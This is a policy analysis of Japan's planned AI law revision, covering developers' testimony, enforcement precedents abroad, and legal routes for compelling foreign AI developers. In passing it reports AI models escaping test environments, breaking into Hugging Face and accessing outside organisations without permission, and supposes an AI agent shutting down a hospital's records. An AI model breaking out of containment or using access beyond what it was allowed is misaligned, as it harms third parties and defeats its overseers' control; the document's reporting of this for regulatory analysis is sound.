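Kyodo reported on 11 November that the government intended to publish its overall plan for the reform by the end of 2026. Jiji reported that the government wanted to finish the bill early, and Faisal reported that it would submit the bill to the ordinary Diet session of 2027. That session normally opens in January and lasts 150 days, so it should end around June unless the Diet extends it. Both houses would have to pass the bill before the session ends.

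Even if the Diet passes the bill in June 2027, the penalties will probably not apply immediately. The 2020 amendments to Japan's telecommunications and personal information laws took about 11 and 22 months, respectively, to come into force. With a similar delay, the first enforceable orders to AI developers would come between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

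## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have said and are likely to do

Enforceable orders are more than a year away, so developers still have time to influence what the bill requires. On 11 November 2026 the working group heard from three Japanese companies, NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, and from Google, OpenAI Japan and Anthropic Japan. The Cabinet Office had asked all six how they saw AI's risks, including cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism, what they were doing about those risks, and which rules, binding or voluntary, they thought necessary.

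### What the companies told the working group

Anthropic Japan asked for binding rules. According to 日本時事新聞, it told the group that voluntary efforts by AI developers were "insufficient", and it supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. The legal duties it listed included reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. The 18 November draft does not require regular risk reports, so on this point Anthropic asked for more than the drafters proposed a week later. Officials could learn about a model's known weaknesses from a six-monthly report before anything had gone wrong, when they might not know what to ask.

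Anthropic also wanted every country to accept the same evaluation of a model and the same report. This would save developers from repeating expensive tests for each government, and Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) could spend its limited staff time on other work. But Japan would rely on tests designed elsewhere, which might not cover requests in Japanese or the old computer systems that Japanese banks run.

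The company also proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process should count towards any legal reporting duty. This is harder to justify, because developers write those reports for publication and choose how much to disclose, so they are unlikely to describe a serious unfixed weakness.

Google was more cautious. It advised against a rigid approach to frontier AI and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit in with existing reports on cyberattacks and to cover only cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. This would keep the number of reports small but leave out near misses and harm abroad. For example, a developer would not have to tell the Japanese government if its AI agent shut down a hospital in Seoul through a flaw that Japanese hospitals shared.

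Google also wanted the same safety standards for all companies, whatever their size or home country and whether or not they publish their models' weights. It has a commercial interest in this because it competes with free open-weight models. Such models might not reach Japan's performance line. When AISI tested how well models could develop attack code, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, according to 日本時事新聞. A line between those scores would cover Claude but not GLM, even though anyone can download GLM and remove its safeguards.

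SB Intuitions, part of the SoftBank group, wanted the law to work the same way wherever a provider was located. It argued that if the rules did not reach services and servers outside Japan, the burden would fall unfairly on companies that took precautions in Japan. A member of the working group had made much the same point on 28 October, as 日本時事新聞 reported from the minutes.

Officials can visit a Tokyo developer's office, question its executives and collect a fine, so that developer will pay people to test safeguards and write reports. A foreign rival that can safely ignore the same demands saves the money and can charge less. The public gains little, because officials cannot enforce the demands on the developers of the most capable models.

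This is mostly a worry about the future, though, because the performance threshold may well exclude every Japanese model at first, and then no Japanese developer would carry the burden. SB Intuitions' interests are also mixed, since SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. On trade secrets, SB Intuitions wanted reports limited to what their purpose requires, without an excessive burden of handing over confidential material, as a foreign developer would.

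The Cabinet Office withheld OpenAI Japan's and Sakana AI's papers. It published NTT's, but 日本時事新聞 could not extract any text from the file. Publishing a paper that explains how criminals misuse a model, for example, could help other criminals, so the secrecy is not a sign that OpenAI opposed the bill.

The 18 November draft has much in common with the published papers. It includes promises to align Japan's rules with those abroad, avoid duplicate reports, take care with trade secrets and cover foreign services. The companies may have influenced the drafters, but some of these ideas were already in circulation. Two weeks before the hearing, the members had discussed how to make the law effective against foreign companies.

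OpenAI and Anthropic were new to this process, and neither had been a witness for the 2025 law. When the government invited comments on the study group's interim report in December 2024, it received 4,557 comments from 1,868 individuals and 38 organisations. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) list of those organisations includes Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Anthropic has since made up for its late start. In October 2025 it opened a Tokyo office, its first in the Asia-Pacific region, and signed a memorandum with AISI on developing evaluation methods and following new developments. On 13 October 2026 co-founder Jack Clark briefed the ruling party on AI-driven cyberattacks, and politicians there asked for closer cooperation between Anthropic, AISI and the government's cybersecurity office. The company was therefore already talking to Japanese officials and politicians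 about the risks the bill addresses, though it could choose what to tell them.

### What they have said in the United States

Anthropic has come to favor stronger government powers over AI. In July 2025 it proposed transparency rules for developers but warned against rigid government standards, because AI evaluation methods become outdated within months, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). By June 2026 it wanted governments to have legal authority to block dangerous models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. It also wanted fines tied to a company's global revenue. Japan's reported fine is far milder, with a fixed maximum of ¥100 million.

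The two positions are compatible, because a law can give a government the power to stop a model without prescribing particular tests. But it would be awkward for Anthropic to call Japan's bill excessive after proposing something tougher.

OpenAI changed its position more abruptly. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to California's governor opposing AI rules that could drive start-ups out of the state. OpenAI opposed SB 53, the state's frontier model safety law, which passed anyway. On 23 August 2026 the company said it supported SB 53 and wanted to strengthen it, according to *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* (김, 2026).

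OpenAI suggested to California that developers be required to monitor for models that bypass security controls and leak other people's confidential information, including during training or testing. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The Japanese draft seems to cover only services already in use, so Japan has not proposed a duty to monitor models during training or testing.

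김 linked the change to a recent incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked an outside organisation. After that, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring even without a law, so supporting the duty added little burden. The company also hopes that state laws will become the model for a single federal standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism". It would presumably like Japan to follow that standard too, and object most to rules that no other government has.

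### What they have done under comparable laws

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a developer of the most advanced models prepares a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the European market. It gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Google signed despite warning that the rules could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. Google therefore prefers that Japan avoid duties before release, as it has requested, but does not make this a condition for doing business.

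California's law requires large developers to have a safety plan, report incidents and publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model. They also have to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Anthropic endorsed the law before it passed, and OpenAI had to follow it despite having opposed it.

Even a company that follows the law may dispute what its own plan requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its published plan called for. OpenAI denied this, saying that the plan was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only in certain circumstances. Japanese officials could face a similar dispute if they issued an order in general terms.

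OpenAI faced a much harsher measure in Italy, where the privacy regulator ordered it at the end of March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in the country. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, and the regulator then set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI told users more about how it used their data, let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training, and asked users in Italy to confirm their age. ChatGPT was available again in Italy on 28 April.

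The case continued long after the service came back. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not notified it of a data breach in March 2023. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, said it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the period, and went to court. OpenAI had changed its product within weeks to get back into the market, but it was willing to spend years contesting the penalty. The failure to notify the regulator is also a warning for Japan, because companies are supposed to report such incidents without being asked.

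By contrast, when the same Italian regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its chatbot in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data within days. Japan's revised Act could also cover DeepSeek.

The closest parallel to the Japanese bill began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of test environments during cybersecurity evaluations. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, through a previously unknown flaw. That summer a recent Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

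OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office judged the documents insufficient. It then sent formal requests covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a small site's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office gained its enforcement powers only in August.

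Some lawyers think that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This gave OpenAI and Anthropic an argument for refusing to reply, but both replied. The Commission was still assessing their answers on 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It could open formal cases that month or in January.

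The replies are good evidence that both companies will answer a regulator that can fine them, even when they might dispute its authority. Because the replies are not public, they are weaker evidence of how complete future answers will be. For companies of this size, the maximum European fine is also far larger than Japan's would be, so the Japanese government cannot assume that its questions will get the same attention.

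The two summer incidents happened during testing. If Japan's law covers only services in use, a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to a similar break-in at a Japanese company, much as those lawyers argue in Europe. The bill could prevent that argument by covering any serious incident caused by a provider's models, including unreleased ones.

### How they might respond in Japan

OpenAI and Anthropic have not said what they would do under the revised Act, so their likely responses can only be inferred. Their record elsewhere makes outright refusal unlikely. They would probably comply with most requests, send Japan material they had already prepared for other regulators, and withhold some details as trade secrets. They could also delay products or leave Japan, but they have much less reason to.

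#### Complying

For a large developer, answering questions and reporting incidents would take a few lawyers and engineers. Changing a safeguard takes more work, but the developer can often make the same change worldwide and may need it for Europe or California anyway. An order that only Japan had issued would be harder to accept, because the developer would have to maintain a separate Japanese version or make its product less useful for everyone.

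Japan would also bear costs, because AISI would need specialists to check the answers and stricter safeguards would sometimes refuse legitimate requests.

The Italian case suggests that OpenAI would comply with an order first and contest it later. But the Italian regulator had made it impossible for OpenAI to operate normally in Italy, whereas Japan would begin with a recommendation that carries no fine. A developer could negotiate at that stage, perhaps for months. It would probably accept a recommendation to improve its monitoring, but it might well go to court over an order to switch off a profitable feature.

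#### Reusing reports

The cheapest way for developers to comply would be to send Japan a report they wrote for the EU or California. Anthropic has asked for this, and the Japanese drafters also want to avoid duplication. Japan would benefit too, because its officials would receive material that a regulator with stronger powers had already demanded.

However, each law requires different information. California generally treats misuse of a model as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model to lock one Japanese hospital's records for a week, the developer might have no California report to copy to Tokyo.

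In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse it had stopped since December 2025. One case involved an apparent Russian intelligence group that had targeted more than 20 organisations, including maritime agencies in Asia. Such reports are useful for studying attackers' methods, but a case from December 2025 would have been nine months old by publication. Anthropic can warn victims and governments sooner, as it did after detecting a spying operation in 2025.

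Developers are therefore very likely to reuse material they have sent elsewhere, which would work well for general information about a model's risks. For incidents, Japan would need its own deadline and definition of serious harm, and a developer could add a short note on the effects in Japan to the report it had sent elsewhere.

#### Holding back trade secrets

A developer could answer every question and still leave out what officials most need. For instance, if officials asked why an agent broke into a supplier's server, the developer could describe its testing programme and give an average failure rate but withhold the failed tests and the agent's logs. It would risk little by doing so unless officials treated the omission as a refusal. Each round of follow-up questions could then take weeks, while other systems remained exposed.

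Some of these objections would be reasonable, since logs can contain customers' private conversations. A developer might also worry that claimants in lawsuits, such as the one over the Hugging Face break-in, could obtain what it had told a government.

Partial answers would probably be the most common difficulty for Japan. The AI Office had to follow up with OpenAI and Anthropic because their documents lacked enough detail, and several large platforms left required items out of their 2026 reports under Japan's own platform law. Neither case shows that the companies were hiding something. A developer that answered nine questions out of ten would be much harder to penalise than one that ignored the letter.

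#### Delaying a release

Developers have often released products later in Europe than elsewhere. Anthropic opened its Claude app to users in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but did not offer it in the European Union until May 2024. OpenAI released the first version of its video generator Sora in many countries in December 2024 and in the EU nearly three months later. The companies did not always explain these delays, and regulation may have been only one cause.

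Google's chatbot Bard is a clearer example. Google postponed its European launch in June 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had received too little information, then launched it the following month after making changes. The delay gave the regulator leverage because Google wanted to enter the market.

A developer that delayed a launch in Japan would lose some sales there and might lose customers to a rival, but Japan could lose more. In 2026, Japanese banks sought early access to Claude Mythos because they needed it to find weaknesses in their own systems, and attackers elsewhere would not wait for a Japanese launch.

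Delaying a new model's release in Japan would also do little to free a developer from the law. OpenAI and Anthropic already have many users there and would still have duties for their existing models. A few delays are plausible, mainly for products that act on a user's behalf or have strong hacking abilities. Delays would become much more likely if Japan required its own tests before release. Google asked it not to, and the November outline does not appear to include such a requirement.

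#### Leaving Japan

Technology companies sometimes withdraw a service because of a law. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014 over a law that required payment to publishers, and reopened it in 2022. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 for a similar reason. In both cases the service was a small part of the company's business, and the company kept its other products in the country.

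Japan's bill asks for no such payments, and chatbots and AI agents are central to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. In February 2025 SoftBank said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its group. That one customer's planned annual spending is nearly 4,800 times the reported maximum fine. Leaving Japan would also deprive businesses there of models they had built their work around, and push some of them towards suppliers that cooperate less with the government.

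OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are very unlikely to leave Japan over the duties in the November outline. An order that threatened their business worldwide, such as a demand to hand over a model's weights, could change that, but the outline contains no such order.

A developer like DeepSeek would have less to lose. If it told Japan what it told Italy, it would not need to close an office or cancel large contracts, and people could still download its open-weight models and run them on their own computers. Japan would then supervise the developers that had agreed to answer while a less cooperative rival avoided the burden. SB Intuitions feared that Japanese companies would face a similar disadvantage.

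## What Japan could do if a US developer still refused

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably answer most Japanese demands, but a law that worked only on willing companies would add little to Article 16. If a US developer refused, Japan would have to show that its law applied to a company in California and then find a way to make the company obey. International law gives countries wide freedom to apply their laws to people abroad, but almost no freedom to enforce them inside another country.

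### Applying a law abroad and enforcing it there

Both principles appear in a 1927 judgment about a collision on the high seas. The French steamer Lotus had hit a Turkish coal ship the year before, killing eight Turks. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected that Turkey had no right to try him.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey on its president's casting vote. It treated the damaged ship like Turkish territory, so the crime had taken effect in Turkey. The judges held that a country may generally apply its laws to acts abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it. But without permission it may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

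Governments later changed the rule for ship collisions by treaty, and most now accept that a country needs a real connection with whatever it regulates. Harmful effects inside the country are one such connection. In 2017 Japan's Supreme Court upheld a surcharge on a Malaysian company in the Samsung group over a cartel in television tubes. Its members had formed it outside Japan and sold the tubes to factories in South-East Asia. But those factories worked for Japanese television makers, which negotiated the prices, so the cartel harmed competition in Japan.

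An American developer that sells an AI agent to a Japanese hospital has a much closer connection with Japan, because the customer is there and any damage would occur there. The 18 November draft would cover only services with this kind of connection, and an objection to that under international law seems unlikely to succeed.

An order to a company abroad is harder to classify. 興津 (2024), in *行政処分・域外適用・国家管轄権*, explains that an administrative decision can apply a law abroad in two ways: some of the facts behind the decision occurred abroad, or the person who must obey it is there. A demand for a Californian developer's test results would fit both descriptions. A connection with Japan is enough if sending the demand only applies Japanese law, but Japan needs American consent if sending it exercises Japanese power on American soil.

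日本時事新聞 reported that the working group's hearing on 11 November left the question of how to make foreign companies comply to later meetings. The draft that followed a week later did not explain how officials would enforce the law abroad.

### Delivering the demand

In a hypothetical case, an American developer's AI agent shuts down the records system of a hospital in Nagoya. The developer has a subsidiary in Tokyo with sales staff and lawyers, but its models, logs and safety engineers are in San Francisco. Officials use the revised Act to demand the logs and the agent's safety test results. The parent company refuses to deal with the officials.

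Officials first have to deliver the demand legally, since a court is unlikely to punish a company for ignoring one it never formally received. If the developer has named a representative in Japan, they can do this in Tokyo the same day. They cannot simply give the demand to the developer's Japanese subsidiary, which is a separate company and may have no authority to accept documents for its parent.

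If the developer had no representative, officials could deliver documents through the Japanese consulate in San Francisco. This normally requires the US government's consent, and a consul cannot force a company to accept a document. The last resort is public notice, in which the authorities announce that a document is waiting and the law treats it as delivered after a set period, which is six weeks for companies abroad under Japan's Antimonopoly Act. The AI bill would need its own clause allowing these methods.

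The Japan Fair Trade Commission faced this problem in 2008, when the Australian mining company BHP Billiton was trying to take over its rival Rio Tinto. Japanese steelmakers bought much of their iron ore from the two companies and feared higher prices. The commission failed to deliver its demand for information through consular channels, so in September it served the demand by public notice. BHP gave up the bid in November, during the financial crisis, and the commission closed the case.

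BHP's large ore sales in Japan did not make the demand any easier to deliver. A six-week delay may be tolerable in a merger case, which takes months anyway. But after the attack in Nagoya, the same agent could shut down other hospitals long before the demand took effect.

### Asking the Tokyo subsidiary

Officials could save time by sending a demand to the developer's Tokyo subsidiary, at least if the subsidiary sells the service and so counts as a provider under the bill. The subsidiary can hardly ignore the demand, because it has staff and property in Japan, but it can hand over only what it has.

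The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the server is abroad (statute text reproduced in 西村高等法務研究所, *｢CLOUD Act 研究会｣報告書 Ver.2.0 【参考資料】 引用条文集*, 2023). This suits the American authorities because the biggest providers have their headquarters in the United States and control their foreign subsidiaries.

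The same wording would help Japan much less. A sales office in Tokyo cannot order its headquarters to send it the logs, so it could truthfully say that it does not control them. Joji Shishido, who chairs the AI working group, should know this problem well, because he also chaired the study group that produced *企業が保有するデータと捜査を巡る法的課題の検討と提言* (2023), a report on investigators' access to data that companies hold.

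The subsidiary's position would be weaker if its engineers could open the logs from Tokyo. The bill could therefore require a company to hand over anything its staff in Japan can normally see. A developer could cut off their access, but if it did so after receiving a demand, prosecutors might treat that as obstruction.

Inspecting the Tokyo office would have similar limits. Officials might find customer complaints, contracts and messages from headquarters, which could show when the developer learned that its agent was dangerous, but they would probably not find the logs. They also cannot normally force their way in during an administrative inspection. A company that keeps them out commits an offence, which the authorities then have to punish.

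A laptop in the office might connect to the developer's servers in the United States, but copying files from those servers could mean exercising Japanese state power there. In a 2021 criminal case, Japan's Supreme Court held that police could copy data from a server abroad without asking the other government if the server was in a country that had joined the Convention on Cybercrime and someone with authority over the data had freely agreed. Japan and the United States have both joined, but a developer that is refusing to hand over its logs is unlikely to agree to let officials copy them.

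### Prosecuting the parent

If the demand has reached the parent company, its refusal is easy to prove, but getting the company into a Japanese court is harder. Prosecutors cannot deliver an indictment by public notice, and the case lapses if the indictment does not reach the accused within two months. A developer could therefore be guilty of ignoring a validly served demand and still avoid a trial. If it had registered a representative under the Companies Act, prosecutors could probably deliver the indictment to that person.

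A fine that a regulator can impose without a criminal trial would avoid this problem. The Diet added such administrative fines to the personal information law on 10 July 2026, as PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains. They can also apply to foreign companies. The accounts of the AI outline describe only ordinary penalties, but the government could still add similar fines to the AI law.

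Prosecutors could also charge the executive who decided to disobey an order. Faisal reported that the maximum prison term would be one year, the same penalty that Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) gives for disobeying the privacy regulator. The extradition treaty between Japan and the United States covers only offences that both countries punish with more than one year in prison. A one-year maximum would not meet that requirement, and an executive in California would have committed no American crime, so the United States would have no duty to extradite them.

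But the time limit for a prosecution stops running while a suspect is outside Japan, so the executive could be arrested on a business trip to Tokyo many years later. For someone whose company has large Japanese customers, that risk might be a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

Japan could ask the United States for help obtaining evidence under the two countries' treaty on mutual assistance in criminal cases, which has been in force since 2006. But US authorities can decline to use compulsion if the conduct would not be a crime in the United States, and ignoring a Japanese regulator would not be a crime there.

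A US federal law known as section 1782 may be more useful. It lets a court order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign proceeding, including a criminal investigation. In 1994 a federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld such an order in a case that Tokyo prosecutors had brought. Judges can refuse requests they find too intrusive, and a developer could fight a request for months. Still, this is probably Japan's best legal route to the logs themselves, since an American court can punish the developer for disobeying its order.

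### Collecting the fine

If a Japanese court convicted the developer and fined it ¥100 million, Japan could not collect the fine through the American courts. The principle goes back to the Supreme Court's 1825 judgment on the Antelope, a ship seized off Florida with captive Africans on board. Chief Justice John Marshall explained that American courts would not punish a ship for breaking another country's ban on the slave trade, because "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another".

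The US Supreme Court explained what counts as a penal law in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). A New York law made directors who signed false statements about their company's capital personally liable for its debts. Huntington, a creditor, won a judgment against a director in New York and tried to collect it in Maryland, where the courts refused because they considered the law penal. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the law let Huntington recover money he was owed. It held that a law was penal in this sense if it punished a wrong against the public, but not if it gave a remedy to the person the wrong had injured.

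A Japanese fine for defying an official order would fail this test because it punishes a wrong against the public and goes to the state. California's law on foreign money judgments also excludes fines and other penalties. Courts consider a payment's purpose as well as its name. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that a French court's €2 million award against a San Francisco art publisher was not a penalty, partly because the money went to the copyright holder.

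The hospital in Nagoya could therefore have more success collecting money in California than the Japanese government. If a Japanese court ordered the developer to pay it ¥2 billion in damages, 20 times the maximum fine, an American court could enforce the judgment as compensation, provided that the Japanese court had jurisdiction and the proceedings were fair.

Governments sometimes agree to collect money for each other. 池場 (2024) notes in *在外の滞納者に対する電子的手段を用いた納付催告等について* that Japan cannot ask another country for help collecting unpaid taxes if that country has opted out or its treaty with Japan has no collection clause. Japan's tax treaty with the United States has such a clause, but it would not cover a fine under an AI law.

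Japan would not need American help if the developer had enough property in Japan. Prosecutors can collect a fine much as they would a civil debt, by seizing the company's bank accounts, its Japanese trademarks and money that others owe it. The authorities could claim payments that customers make directly to the American parent. Payments to the Tokyo subsidiary belong to a separate company that has not been convicted, but the authorities could still seize the parent's stake in the subsidiary and any fees the subsidiary owes its parent.

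These assets should easily cover the ¥100 million fine if the developer has large Japanese customers. For example, two hours' worth of SoftBank's planned payments for OpenAI's products would be enough, provided SoftBank owed them to the company that the court had fined. But collecting the fine would not give officials the logs, and a rich developer might be content to pay and keep withholding them.

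### Pressure that needs no court

The government can publish a company's name, stop buying from it and warn its customers, wherever the company keeps its logs. Ministries already follow a 2025 guideline on buying generative AI, and they could add a requirement that suppliers answer official questions about serious incidents. The developer in the hypothetical case would then risk losing access to Gennai, the government's AI service for its staff. Japan would have to write the requirement carefully, because trade agreements limit how it can treat foreign suppliers.

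Japan has excluded suppliers without going to court before. In December 2018, ministries agreed to consider security risks as well as price when buying IT equipment. The agreement named no company, but the press widely understood it to exclude the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Ministries could buy similar equipment from other companies. Dropping Anthropic would be harder, because the government sought access to Claude Mythos for its own cyber defences.

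Industry regulators could also help. The Financial Services Agency, which supervises how banks manage outside contractors, could ask the largest banks how they would cope if an AI supplier refused to explain a serious failure. The banks would pass the question on to the developer, and might insist on a right to incident logs in their next contract. They would then have a private claim that American courts can enforce, which the Japanese state lacks.

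If the agent in Nagoya had also exposed patients' records, the Personal Information Protection Commission could demand a report and inspect premises under the privacy law it enforces. The commission could ask only about personal data, but a report on how the agent obtained the records might explain much of the break-in. The developer would also face two regulators, which would make it harder to present its refusal as a dispute with a single ministry.

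The law firm Hogan Lovells advises overseas companies that, even without binding rules, they face serious commercial and reputational risks in Japan if they cannot explain or justify their AI systems. It expects the government's own use of AI to influence what the market demands. Lawyers have an interest in stressing such risks, but the advice is plausible for companies that supply hospitals or banks.

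All this pressure depends on customers having an alternative. If only one American developer refused, its customers could move to a rival, though rebuilding their systems might take some months. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rejected the same demand, a Japanese bank would have no comparable alternative, and its regulator would be reluctant to force it to use weaker tools.

### Whether Japan could block the service

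The government could order the developer to suspend its service in Japan. If the developer also ignored that order, officials might want Japanese internet providers to block the service. This would raise a constitutional problem, because Article 21 of the constitution forbids censorship and protects the secrecy of communications. The Telecommunications Business Act makes it a crime for providers to violate that secrecy, and Chambers, a legal publisher, lists protecting it among the main duties of everyone who provides telecommunications services in Japan. To block a site, a provider has to check where its customers are trying to connect, including customers uninvolved in the dispute.

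Japanese providers have blocked images of child sexual abuse since 2011. They rely on a rule in the Penal Code that excuses an otherwise criminal act if it is the only way to avert a present danger and does no more harm than it prevents. In April 2018 the government suggested that providers could also block three sites that carried pirated manga and anime. NTT agreed, and one of its customers sued. A government panel then tried to draft a law on blocking, but its members had not agreed by October.

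A developer's refusal to hand over documents would be a much weaker justification for blocking its service. Blocking ChatGPT, for example, would cut off a vast number of people to punish one company, when officials would still have milder measures available. Such a block would very probably be illegal under current law. The case for blocking would be stronger if an AI service were attacking hospitals at the time, but internet providers could then try to block only the attack traffic.

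The Diet could pass a law allowing internet providers to block AI services. To survive a constitutional challenge, the law would probably have to be limited to grave and immediate dangers and require a court's approval. Blocking might still achieve little, because many companies use American models through cloud services or other companies' apps, and individuals can get around a block with a virtual private network, which hides what they are connecting to.

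Removing an app from Apple's and Google's stores would not involve monitoring anyone's communications. But the reported outline gives officials no power to order this, so they would have to ask the two companies to do it. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and anyone with a web browser could still use the service online.

### Representatives in the European Union and South Korea

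The European Union and South Korea make foreign AI companies appoint someone officials can contact. *EU AI法 50条の概説* (工藤, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act covers providers that put AI on the European market, wherever they are based. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers acts abroad that affect its market or users.

| | European Union | South Korea | Japan's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
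| Who must name a representative | Foreign providers of general-purpose models, except free open-source models without systemic risk | AI companies with no Korean office that pass a size test, such as a million daily users in the country | No duty reported |
| Main tasks | Keep technical documents for 10 years and give the AI Office information on request | Submit the results of safety measures and help carry them out | None reported |
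| Maximum fine for naming nobody | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | ₩30 million, about $20,000 | None reported |

The European representative must check that the provider has drawn up the required documents. If it believes the provider is breaking its duties, it must resign and inform the AI Office. The office could therefore learn of a US provider's refusal even if the provider said nothing.

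A breach by a Korean agent counts as a breach by the foreign company, but the fine is very small, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean politicians already want to change the Act. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

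日本時事新聞 lists five items from the 18 November draft, and none is a duty to name a representative. Press accounts of the final outline do not mention such a duty either, though the drafters may have left it for the bill. It would be a small burden on developers, and Japan already imposes it under its telecommunications and platform laws. It could have saved officials more than six weeks in the Nagoya case.

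A company that refuses every other demand can also refuse to name a representative. In an August 2024 paper, the communications ministry was still asking how to strengthen enforcement against foreign companies that had never notified it of their business. The AI bill would therefore need a penalty for failing to name a representative, with public notice as a fallback. It could also borrow a recent change to South Korea's privacy law, which requires a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to name that subsidiary as its agent. In Japan, this would stop a developer with a staffed Tokyo office from sending officials to an outside law firm that knows nothing about its models.

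### Companies with no Japanese office

Most of these measures would be much weaker against a company like DeepSeek, if it has no office or substantial assets in Japan. Officials could serve a demand on it by public notice, but an indictment might never reach it, and if a court fined it, there might be nothing to seize. Cautious customers would already know of it, because the government warned ministries in February 2025 about using DeepSeek, which stores its users' data in China.

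South Korea's experience is more encouraging. Its privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in early 2025, at about the same time as Italy's. DeepSeek appointed an agent in South Korea and admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, rather than disputing the law as it did in Italy. It suspended new downloads of its app in February on the regulator's advice and restored them in late April after making changes.

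It is unclear why DeepSeek treated the two regulators so differently. It may have valued the Korean market more, or found the Korean requests easier to meet. A company with no local office can still choose to cooperate if it values the market enough. Japan could encourage this by asking app stores and payment companies for help, but it could not count on getting the cooperation that Korea did.

### Open-weight models

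Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without the developer, so the developer receives no logs and cannot fix or switch off the copies. Even if the developer answered every question from Japanese officials, it could not tell them who had used its model to attack the hospital in Nagoya. People could also keep sharing their copies after an order to withdraw the model.

Officials would have more success with companies in Japan that run such a model for others. A Tokyo cloud company that offers a powerful open-weight model would be providing an AI service. Its logs and managers would be in Japan, so officials could question it, inspect it and collect a fine. The 18 November draft was cautious about putting the same duties on companies that build on another provider's AI, but it assumed the law had already made that AI safe. A company that ran DeepSeek's weights without DeepSeek's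 involvement could hardly use that reasoning to avoid the duties.

This could heavily burden a small start-up, which might be able to filter requests and keep logs but could not afford to retrain the model. The usage threshold might exempt it, but then dangerous services could escape the law by staying small. If the threshold were a million users, 20 companies could each serve 100,000 people with the same model, and the law would cover none of them. The bill could avoid this gap by counting a model's users across all the companies that offer it, though officials would then have to work out who was using which model.

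A criminal who runs a copy of an open-weight model at home offers no service to anyone, so the revised Act would not apply. The police could prosecute under existing law if they found the person, who might well be in another country. AISI could help by testing powerful open-weight models as soon as they come out and telling hospitals and banks which weaknesses to fix first.

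## How the US government might respond

A US developer that objected to a Japanese demand could ask its own government for help. US officials could press Japan to soften the bill before the Diet votes on it, threaten tariffs once it is law, or forbid the developer from sharing certain information with Japan. They could also decide not to oppose the bill, since they want to know about dangerous models too.

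No US official, agency, lawmaker or trade group appears to have commented publicly on the bill by early December 2026. Jiji Press's English report, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, came out the day after Thanksgiving, and the bill's outline lacked the details that matter most to American companies, such as the performance threshold. Any forecast therefore has to be based on what the two countries have promised each other and how the US government has treated similar rules.

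### The 2019 digital trade agreement

The two governments signed the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement on 7 October 2019, during Donald Trump's first term. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy, still publishes it as *U.S.-Japan Digital Trade Agreement Text* (2019).

Article 17 of the *Agreement between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (2019), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, protects source code (the instructions that programmers write) and any algorithm expressed in it. Japan may not demand either as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using an American company's software. But a regulator or court may require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The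 code keeps its status as a trade secret.

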